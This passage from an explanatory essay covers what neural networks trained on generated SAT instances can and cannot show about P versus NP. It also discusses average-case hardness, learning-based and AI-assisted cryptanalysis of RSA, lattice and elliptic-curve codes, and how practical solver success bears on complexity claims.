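Their proof uses coNP, the class of problems in which every instance whose answer is *no* has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. SAT is probably not in coNP, since nobody knows a form of short evidence that works for every unsatisfiable formula. Most theorists believe that NP and coNP differ.

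A fast program can use random bits to produce formulas together with correct labels. It might choose an assignment first and then write only clauses that the assignment satisfies, or it might start from a known contradiction and disguise it. For any such program, the random bits it used are short evidence for the label, because anyone who has them can rerun the program and confirm that it produces the same formula and the same answer. This works for "unsatisfiable" as well as for "satisfiable", so classifying the program's formulas is in both NP and coNP. If that task were NP-hard, NP would equal coNP.

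So unless NP = coNP, the network trains on an easier problem than the one it is meant to solve. Also assuming NP ≠ coNP, no such program can produce every formula, because its random bits would be short evidence for each formula's label, and some unsatisfiable formulas have no such evidence.

Yehuda and colleagues tested how much this matters on an NP-complete database problem, which asks whether the results of one query always include those of another. A theorem prover labelled a small set of query pairs, and a program rewrote each into 99 more pairs with the same answer. After 15 million training examples, a network reached 94.2% accuracy on new pairs made in the same way. This test overstated how well the network had learned the problem. Its accuracy was lower on all 537 million pairs of a certain small size, where always answering no would score above 90%, and lower still on a balanced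 set of larger pairs.

They also construct an NP-hard problem for which every fast generator is nearly useless. In the long instances such a generator produces, the first bit almost always predicts the label, but it does not reliably do so for instances in general. They conjecture that many familiar problems have a milder version of this flaw.

The theorem has a large gap, which Yehuda and colleagues acknowledge, because a developer can generate formulas without labels and run a slow solver to label them. If labelling takes a minute per formula, a thousand processors can label ten million formulas in a week. But this becomes impractical as the formulas grow. If each extra variable doubled the solving time, the same job with ten more variables would take about nineteen years. Developers who use a solver can therefore get representative examples of small instances, but have to hope that the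 network also works on larger ones. The theorem doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score the network's attempts.

"Easier" also means only that the sampled problem isn't NP-hard. For example, a program could multiply two large random primes and generate the question of whether the product has a prime factor below some number. The theorem applies because the program can compute the answer from the primes it chose. But if the primes are large enough, nobody has a practical way to find the answer from the product alone. Cryptographers rely on problems like this one.

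### Why codes have to be hard on average

A code needs a problem that is hard for almost every instance its key generator produces. Each user has a different key, chosen at random, and if an attacker could break one key in a hundred, the code would be worthless because nobody could tell whose messages were safe. An NP-hard problem may not meet this requirement, since it may have only a few hard instances.

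Cryptography also needs instances that come with their solutions, because the intended recipient has to be able to read the message. Someone who generates a random 3-SAT formula near the threshold usually knows no more about its solution than an attacker does. Professor Grouse has the same problem in Pessiland, where he can't solve the hard problems he sets.

For some lattice problems, which concern regular grids of points in many dimensions, theorists have proved that an algorithm for random instances would yield one for the worst instances of a related problem. Gamarnik would like a similar result for large groups of acquaintances in random graphs but considers it beyond current proof techniques. Such a result shows that random instances are hard if the worst instances of the related problem are hard, which is still an assumption.

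### Learning as codebreaking

The rule for decrypting AES with a fixed key is short, but if the cipher is secure, no method can learn it quickly. *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* cites a similar result for public-key codes. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved in a 1994 paper that a fast method for learning small circuits, or even small neural networks with a fixed number of layers, would make it possible to factor large numbers and break public-key codes.

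A toy version of the RSA code shows why. The public key is the pair 33 and 3. To encrypt a message, the sender cubes it and takes the remainder after dividing by 33, so 4 becomes 64 and then 31. The recipient, who knows that $33 = 3 \times 11$, can work out that raising to the seventh power undoes the cubing, and $31^7$ does leave a remainder of 4. With real keys, which are hundreds of digits long, nobody has published a practical way to find the decrypting power without knowing the factors.

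The key is public, so an attacker can still encrypt as many messages as they like. Encrypting 2 gives 8, and encrypting 5 gives 26. Each pair is a training example with the encrypted number as the input and the original as the right answer. A small circuit that computes the seventh power of the input gets every example right. A learner that succeeded whenever a small circuit fits the data would therefore produce a program that decrypts new messages, without the attacker needing the factors.

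The circuit can also be shallow. Suppose each example lists the encrypted number and the remainders from squaring it repeatedly, which for 31 are 4 and then 16. The circuit then only has to multiply $31 \times 4 \times 16 = 1984$ and take the remainder, which is 4. A modest network with a fixed number of layers can do this even for keys of realistic length, so training may fail to find a solution even when a small, shallow one exists.

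Kearns and Valiant's result is a stronger barrier than Blum and Rivest's theorem about three-node networks. A larger network can remove the difficulty Blum and Rivest found, but not the one Kearns and Valiant found, which applies to any learner that predicts accurately, whatever form its program takes. However, Kearns and Valiant's result assumes that factoring is hard on average, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It also concerns data produced by encryption, so it gives no reason to think that speech or protein structures are hard to learn.

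### Networks against lattice codes

Many of the newer codes depend on a problem called learning with errors, which already has the form of a learning problem. The task is to recover a secret list of numbers from examples. Each example gives random coefficients and the sum of the secret numbers weighted by them, reduced to a remainder and then altered slightly. If the secret numbers are 3 and 5 and the coefficients are 2 and 4, the sum is 26, which leaves 9 after division by 17, and the published value might be 10. The codes rely on these small errors to make the secret hard to recover, since elimination would find it quickly without them. *SALSA* (Wenger, 2022) notes that machine learning usually relies on the opposite assumption, that a model can learn despite noise.

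Wenger's attack, the first to train networks on this problem, worked for secrets of up to 128 numbers, nearly all of them zero. A successor, *SALSA VERDE* (2023), reached 512. The smallest setting of ML-KEM, the main American standard for exchanging keys, also has 512 secret numbers, but they aren't mostly zeros. Having so many zeros makes a secret easier to recover with conventional attacks too. *TAPAS* (2025), which published datasets for this line of research, tested the two existing AI attacks only on mostly-zero secrets of a kind they could already recover.

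Neither these attacks nor the conventional ones threaten the standard settings. Wenger reports that the best conventional attacks on the codes then under consideration take time exponential in the size of the lattice. The networks have found secrets in deliberately weakened versions of the problem, which is useful to know for anyone considering deploying such a version for speed, but these results don't show that training can find secrets in the full-strength version.

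AI has made more progress by doing mathematics than by training on encrypted examples. In November 2026 Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for some lattice problems with a regular algebraic structure, the kind used in the new standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, gives its running time as $n^{O(\log n)}$, slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential, when the number of structured blocks is fixed and their size $n$ grows.

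The hidden constant is again decisive. At $n = 256$, the block size in the standards, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is only $2^{64}$, but CIRG estimates that the actual attack would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. The standards also become stronger by adding blocks rather than enlarging them, while the algorithm does best on large blocks. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, therefore advises people who already use these codes to do nothing for now, though cryptographers worry that someone will improve the attack. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, but CIRG mentions that others have used the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to get slightly subexponential ones on structured lattices.

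### The findings of December 2026

A separate discovery concerns cryptography that protects the internet now. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. According to the notice, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". British officials confirmed that the discovery was real and said there was no immediate threat.

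Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. According to the statement, they don't affect the American post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. The companies are withholding their methods.

They also didn't say which codes were affected. The New York Times has since reported that the weakness is in elliptic curve cryptography, which protects web browsing, messaging and cryptocurrencies. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption*, relays the newspaper's account that an attack wouldn't need a quantum computer. The attack may apply only to a weaker version of the method, and its severity is unknown. Fortnow adds in *Cryptography Primer* (Computational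 Complexity, 9 December 2026) that the weaknesses almost surely don't extend to ciphers with a shared secret key, such as AES, or to secure hash functions.

### Why a broken code says little about NP-hard problems

Elliptic curve codes depend on a discrete logarithm problem. Given a rule for adding points on a curve, the task is to find how many times one must add a known starting point to itself to reach a given end point. RSA depends on factoring. Recht (2026), in *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, explains that both problems are in NP and coNP.

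For factoring, the yes-or-no question is whether a number has a prime factor below some limit. For 8,051 and a limit of 90, the answer is yes, and the factor 83 is the evidence. If the limit is 50, the answer is no, and the full factorisation, $83 \times 97$, is the evidence. Anyone can multiply the two numbers, confirm that both are prime, and see that neither is below 50. A polynomial-time method for confirming that a number is prime has been known since 2002. For discrete logarithms, the question might be whether the number of additions is below a limit, and that number is evidence for either answer.

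If either problem were NP-complete, every problem in NP would translate into one with short proofs for both yes and no answers. NP would then equal coNP, which few theorists believe. A fast algorithm for NP-complete problems would break these codes, but the reverse doesn't follow. For example, a complete break of elliptic-curve cryptography would not provide a method for solving SAT or the travelling salesman problem.

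Recht goes further and finds it odd that factoring is hard. Problems where both a yes and a no answer can be backed by short evidence tend to turn out easy, and he considers the claim that all of them are in P one of the more plausible conjectures. A few problems from game theory were exceptions until an OpenAI result in November 2026 gave them efficient algorithms. By his count, only factoring, discrete logarithms and a problem about untangling knots remain. The conjecture would be very bad for the security of RSA and elliptic curves, so it conflicts with the common view that the world is Cryptomania. But it is compatible with P ≠ NP, so someone who believes it could learn of a weakness in elliptic curves without changing their mind about NP-hard problems.

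### Is cryptography still safe in Optiland?

The findings count against Fortnow's claim that cryptography survives in Optiland. He wrote in 2022 that machine-learning algorithms had not broken cryptographic protocols, "nor are they ever expected to". That forecast holds up for networks that learn from encrypted examples, the kind of learning Kearns and Valiant's theorem concerns. But he seems much too confident about AI systems that search for mathematical attacks as a human cryptographer would. Cryptographic security proofs nearly always assume that some problem is hard, and a good enough mathematician, human or AI, may find that it isn't.

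Fortnow had allowed for something like this in the same article, which points out that a mathematical breakthrough could make factoring easy without a quantum computer and recommends having several kinds of public-key code. The post-quantum standards now serve that purpose, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to them by the middle of 2027. Replacing the old codes doesn't protect messages that someone has already recorded, and the NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data to read later. Fortnow conceded in December that AI could break the replacements too.

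Breaking every public-key code with AI would not necessarily bring the benefits of P = NP. If shared-key ciphers and hash functions stayed secure, we would be in what Impagliazzo calls Minicrypt, a world where strangers can no longer agree on a secret in public but some NP problems are still hard on average.

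## Which conclusions about complexity follow from practical success

A solver's success on every instance it is given does not show that the problem is easy or that P is close to NP, though people often conclude that it does. Suppose a developer trains a neural network to decide whether formulas with 200 variables are satisfiable. The formulas all come from one company's tools for checking chip designs. On 10,000 new formulas from the same tools, the network is right 9,990 times, or 99.9%.

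Showing that SAT is in P would take a much broader statement:

$$\exists A\;\exists p\;\forall n\;\forall x \in \{0,1\}^n:\ A \text{ decides } x \text{ correctly within } p(n) \text{ steps.}$$

One algorithm $A$ must correctly solve every input of every length, within a time bound given by one polynomial $p$. The test uses only inputs of one size from one source, and it allows some wrong answers.

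### From the sample to its source

The usual 95% upper confidence limit is the error rate $q$ at which ten or fewer mistakes would happen only one time in twenty:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{10}\binom{10000}{i}q^i(1-q)^{10000-i} = 0.05.$$

The solution is $q \approx 0.0017$. If the test formulas were independent draws, the developer can be fairly confident that the network errs on at most 0.17% of the company's 200-variable formulas. Statistics alone can't justify a broader conclusion.

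Suppose all ten mistakes were on formulas about multiplier circuits, which made up 0.1% of the test. The network could then fail on every formula from a second company that designs only multipliers, even though the 0.17% limit would still be right for the first company. We can apply the limit to the second company only if we know how the two sources are related. If no formula is more than ten times as likely there as at the first company, the error rate is at most 1.7%. If some formulas may be 600 times as likely, the limit exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Bogdanov and Trevisan describe how average-case theory builds this comparison into its reductions, which may make an input more likely by at most a polynomial factor so that rare failures stay rare.

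The test is just as uninformative about larger formulas. An error rate of 0.1% at 200 variables is consistent with errors that grow in proportion to the number of variables, but also with errors that double for every 25 variables added. At 400 variables, the rate would be 0.2% in the first case and 25.6% in the second. Testing at 400 would distinguish these two cases, but no finite set of sizes can establish how a solver behaves as formulas grow without limit. For example, $2^n$ never exceeds $n^{27}$ between 2 and 200 variables, so running times in that range can fit under a polynomial even if they grow exponentially.

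The network's answers are also unverified. If it outputs only "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", its ten mistakes look the same as its correct answers. Someone who needs proof would have to treat every answer of "unsatisfiable" as "don't know". If half the formulas are unsatisfiable, a network that is right 99.9% of the time would therefore settle at most the other half.

Even the "satisfiable" answers need a satisfying assignment to prove them correct. The developer could look for one by fixing the variables one at a time and running the network on each shortened formula. But the shortened formulas don't come from the company's tools, so the 0.17% figure no longer applies. Even if the error rate stayed at 0.1% and the errors were independent, the network would have only an 82% chance of classifying 200 such formulas correctly.

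### How close is close?

The claim that P is close to NP can be made precise in at least one way, using the limits on heuristics that Hemaspaandra and Williams review. If a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem made only polynomially many errors at each input length, then P would equal NP, and the problem would itself be in P.

No test could come close to confirming the accuracy required. For inputs of 10,000 bits, a cubic allowance permits $10^{12}$ errors among $2^{10000}$ strings, or fewer than one in $10^{2998}$. Even somewhat weaker accuracy, with the number of errors growing more slowly than $2^{n^{\varepsilon}}$ for every $\varepsilon > 0$, would imply what few theorists believe, that the polynomial hierarchy collapses, meaning that all its levels above some point are the same.

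Error counts are also a fragile measure because they depend on how a problem is encoded. *Frequency of Correctness versus Average-Case Polynomial Time and Generalized Juntas* (2008) points out that an NP-complete problem can have a good heuristic under one encoding but not under another, even if translating between the two is fast in both directions.

### An opponent who knows the solver

A solver's high accuracy on one source of problem instances implies nothing about whether P = NP. However, if a fast solver were highly accurate on every source that a fast program can generate, P would equal NP. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma proved this in *If NP Languages are Hard on the Worst-Case* (2007) by showing how to use a solver's code to find instances it gets wrong.

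Their method starts with a search procedure. Given a formula that the solver classifies as satisfiable, the procedure fixes variables one by one, keeping only versions that the solver also classifies as satisfiable. It either reaches a satisfying assignment or gets stuck. If it gets stuck, the solver has classified a formula as satisfiable but has classified it as unsatisfiable both with the next variable set to true and with that variable set to false, so at least one of the three answers is wrong.

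Now consider the statement "some satisfiable formula of length $n$ makes this search fail". Anyone can check it quickly if given the formula and a satisfying assignment, so it translates into a SAT formula $\varphi$. If P ≠ NP, the statement is true for infinitely many $n$, since otherwise the search would be a fast algorithm for SAT. For any such $n$, running the search on $\varphi$ has three possible outcomes:

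- The solver calls $\varphi$ unsatisfiable, which is a mistake.
- The search gets stuck, and at least one of three formulas is a mistake.
- The search finds an assignment for $\varphi$, which spells out a satisfiable formula that makes the search fail. Running the search on that formula must then expose a mistake.

The method therefore produces at most three formulas, and the solver is wrong about at least one. Vereshchagin showed in *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper* that, if no fast randomised algorithm solves SAT, an opponent can bring the error rate close to one third even against a randomised solver.

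Gutfreund and colleagues use the name Super-Heuristica for a world where NP problems are hard in the worst case but each has a single heuristic that does well on every source of instances. Their theorem rules this world out. If P ≠ NP, a heuristic for an NP-hard problem can do well only on particular distributions, so people who call a problem "easy in practice" have to specify which distributions they mean.

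The theorem gives each solver its own bad source, and a different solver might do well on that source, so the theorem doesn't provide the single hard source that cryptographers need. It also has little bearing on the chip company's network, because the formula $\varphi$ has to describe the network's entire computation. The formula would have far more than 200 variables, too many for the network to take as input.

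### Trained weights as advice

An algorithm for SAT must accept formulas of any length, so a network that accepts only 200-variable formulas isn't one. The complexity class P/poly covers problems that can be solved efficiently with separate help for each input length. A problem is in P/poly if a polynomial-time algorithm can solve it when also given an advice string $a_n$ that depends only on the input length $n$ and is at most polynomially long. Equivalently, as Aaronson explains, a family of polynomial-size circuits solves the problem, with one circuit for each length.

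A trained network fits this description well. Once training ends, the network is a fixed circuit. Its weights are the advice, the same for every formula, and they hold the results of a long computation that isn't repeated for each new formula. milanrosko made a similar point in arguing that AlphaFold's weights store a lot of information about a narrow domain. The limit on the advice's length rules out a table of answers. There are about 10.5 million possible three-literal clauses on 200 variables, so the table would have to list about $2^{10{,}500{,}000}$ formulas.

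The definition doesn't limit how long the advice takes to compute, or even require that it be computable. Suppose the input is a string of $n$ zeros and the question is whether the $n$th computer program ever halts. No algorithm can answer this for every $n$, but one bit of advice for each input length is enough, so the problem is in P/poly.

Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved that if there were perfect networks for SAT, one for each input size, whose size grew only polynomially, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. The hierarchy classifies questions by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate in them. NP questions have the form "is there a $y$ such that…?". The second level includes questions such as "is there an $x$ such that for every $y$…?" and "for every $x$, is there a $y$…?", and each further level adds another alternation.

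The proof exchanges the two phrases. Take a question of the form "for every $x$, is there a $y$ such that $A(x,y)$ holds?", where $A$ is a fast check. If small circuits could solve SAT, one small circuit $C$ could find a suitable $y$ for each $x$, which gives

$$\forall x\,\exists y\; A(x,y) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \exists C\,\forall x\; A(x, C(x)).$$

Suppose Black must have a good reply to every move by White in a game. If small circuits solved SAT on every input, then whenever those replies existed, one compact rulebook would cover them all. The two kinds of question at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy would then be equally powerful, and every higher level would reduce to the second.

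Most theorists don't believe that the polynomial hierarchy collapses, so they expect no family of polynomial-size networks to be right on every formula, however much training the networks get. Aaronson notes that, as far as anyone knows, this is a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. Even if P ≠ NP, polynomial-size circuits that are right on every formula might exist.

Even if a perfect network existed for each formula length, that alone wouldn't prove P = NP, because someone would still have to find the weights. If finding them takes $2^n$ steps for formulas of length $n$, a user with a formula of a new length needs exponential time, however fast the finished network runs. P = NP would follow if one training procedure provably built a correct network for each length in polynomial time, because running the procedure and then the network would be a polynomial-time algorithm.

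### The claim that success can support

The network's success supports a claim about a problem together with a source of instances. Bogdanov and Trevisan define heuristic polynomial time, or HeurP, for a problem $L$ paired with distributions $D_n$, one for each size $n$. The pair is in HeurP if some algorithm $A$ takes an input $x$, the size $n$ and a tolerated error rate $\delta$, always finishes in time polynomial in $n/\delta$, and satisfies

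$$\Pr_{x\sim D_n}\big[A(x;n,\delta)\neq L(x)\big]\le\delta \quad\text{for every } n \text{ and every } \delta>0.$$

The running time may increase as the error rate falls, but only polynomially. If the running time is $(n/\delta)^2$, cutting the error rate from 0.1% to 0.01% makes it a hundred times as long. A network with a fixed size and error rate doesn't meet this definition. The circuit version, HeurP/poly, fits trained networks better because it allows a new circuit for each input size and doesn't limit the time spent finding it.

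Suppose the developer also trains networks for 100, 400 and 800 variables, and the number of weights needed for any fixed accuracy grows slowly with the number of variables. This would be evidence, though not proof, that SAT paired with this company's formulas is in HeurP/poly. The claim is useful to the company and compatible with P ≠ NP.

For one distribution, a low error rate does imply success on every input. This distribution gives each string a probability that depends on the length of its shortest description. "The first formula of length $n$ that this solver gets wrong" is a short description, so for large $n$ that formula has a probability above $1/n^3$. A solver with an error rate below $1/n^3$ therefore makes no mistakes at that length. Nobody can test a solver this way, though, because no efficient program can draw samples from the distribution.

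Hemaspaandra and Williams suggest compressibility as a general property of practical formulas, which might replace "this company's formulas." Engineers' software writes these formulas from designs with many repeated parts, so a short program can often reproduce a very long formula. But a fast algorithm for all highly compressible formulas would imply EXP = NEXP, the counterpart of P = NP for exponential time limits, which theorists also doubt. Standard solvers are known to fail on some compressible formulas, such as those stating that a number of pigeons can fit into fewer holes with one pigeon per hole. If practical formulas are easy, they must have some further regularity that nobody has yet identified.

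### What P ≠ NP and P = NP would leave open

The opposite inference, from P ≠ NP to failure in practice, has the same gaps. The strongest general result about hard inputs is a theorem by Nancy Lynch, which *Report on Generic Case Complexity* (2007) describes. Any problem outside P has an infinite set of inputs, called a complexity core, such that every algorithm for the problem exceeds any given polynomial time limit on all but finitely many of them. Unlike the formulas of Gutfreund and colleagues, these inputs are hard for all algorithms at once. But the theorem doesn't imply that they arise in practice. Each algorithm may be fast on any finite number of them, which could include all those that fit in a computer.

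Nobody has shown that P ≠ NP rules out Heuristica, a possible world in which no efficient way of generating problem instances produces ones that are hard on average. Goldberg and colleagues explain why the same question is difficult to settle for the polynomial hierarchy. Proving that worst-case hardness implies average-case hardness for the hierarchy is equivalent to proving a statement about estimating the length of the shortest program that produces a given string within a time limit. They also proved that no argument can establish this statement if it would work equally well when every program could consult an extra source of answers, whatever that source was. Many standard proofs in complexity theory are of this kind.

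P = NP could be equally disappointing if the polynomial had a huge exponent. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* gives the growth rates $1.00000001^n$ and $n^{10000}$ as an example. On an input of a billion symbols, the exponential algorithm takes about 22,000 steps and the polynomial one takes $10^{90000}$. The polynomial algorithm becomes faster only above about 31 trillion symbols, where both take far too long to run. Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis would be a milder result, and it too could improve growth rates without producing a usable program.

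Researchers already know an algorithm that would run in polynomial time if P = NP. Leonid Levin's universal search alternates among all possible programs, checks their outputs, and stops when one produces a valid solution. If a fast program for finding solutions exists, the search eventually reaches it, and Aaronson explains that the other programs slow it down only polynomially. But if that program is 1,000 bits long, a simple version of the search may have to share its time among some $10^{301}$ others. A proof of P = NP might also show that a fast program exists without identifying it. For some graph problems, a fast algorithm provably exists but depends on a finite list that nobody knows how to find.

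### What would count as evidence

Practical success would be better evidence about NP as a whole if the test instances were hard for a known reason. The best theoretical candidate is bounded halting, which asks whether there is some piece of evidence that would make a given program accept a given input within $t$ steps. Bogdanov and Trevisan present a proof that if this problem is easy on average for random programs and inputs, then every NP problem is easy on average for inputs drawn from any distribution that a fast program can sample.

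This would still not give P = NP, and a score of 99.9% on random programs would be almost worthless. The proof translates each NP problem into questions about one particular program. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the probability of drawing it at random is about $10^{-301}$, so a solver could fail on every question about it without affecting the score.

Formulas made from factoring are more practical. *Hard instance generation for SAT* describes how to multiply two large random primes and translate the problem of recovering them from the product into a formula. With 256-bit primes, the formula has 63,000 variables. The developer knows the right answer in advance because the primes give the only satisfying assignment. Adding a clause that excludes this assignment makes the formula unsatisfiable. These formulas are believed to be hard because factoring is believed to be hard. But factoring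 is probably not NP-complete, so a solver that succeeded on them might have found a way to factor rather than a way to solve SAT.

On instances like these, or on random 3-SAT near its threshold, a curve of running time against instance size at fixed accuracy is more informative than a score at one size. Even exponential growth as slow as $1.02^n$ soon stands out. Doubling the number of variables from 200 to 400 multiplies the time by 52, the next doubling by about 2,750, and the third by 7.6 million, while $n^3$ growth would multiply it by 8 each time. To support a conclusion about P instead of P/poly, the time has to include training a new network at each size.

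Another useful test is to search deliberately for instances that a solver is slow to solve. Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026), in *Hard Instances on Demand*, start with problems that take a solver a fraction of a second. A general-purpose optimiser then changes the problem, times the solver, and uses the result to choose the next change, up to 100,000 times in a run. The optimiser needs no information about how the solver works.

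Their hardest SAT formula had at most 1,000 clauses on 200 variables. Even the fastest of three solvers took 26 times as long on it as on the hardest formula from an equally large random sample. Some of their travelling salesman maps with only 20 cities took several times longer to solve than a 229-city map, the hardest they measured from a classical library. A solver can therefore be fast on average and still take far longer on some instances, even small ones.

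Fravel and colleagues say the method works for any reproducible measurement, so the chip developer could use it to look for wrong answers instead of slow ones. If 100,000 attempts found none, this would support a broader claim than testing 10,000 formulas from the company's tools would. The claim would still be limited to 200 variables and to the kinds of formula the optimiser could reach.

Only a proof can cover every formula of every size. A proof that an algorithm solves SAT in polynomial time would establish P = NP without any tests. To learn whether the algorithm was useful, someone would still have to work out its exponent and constants, or run it on formulas like the chip company's.
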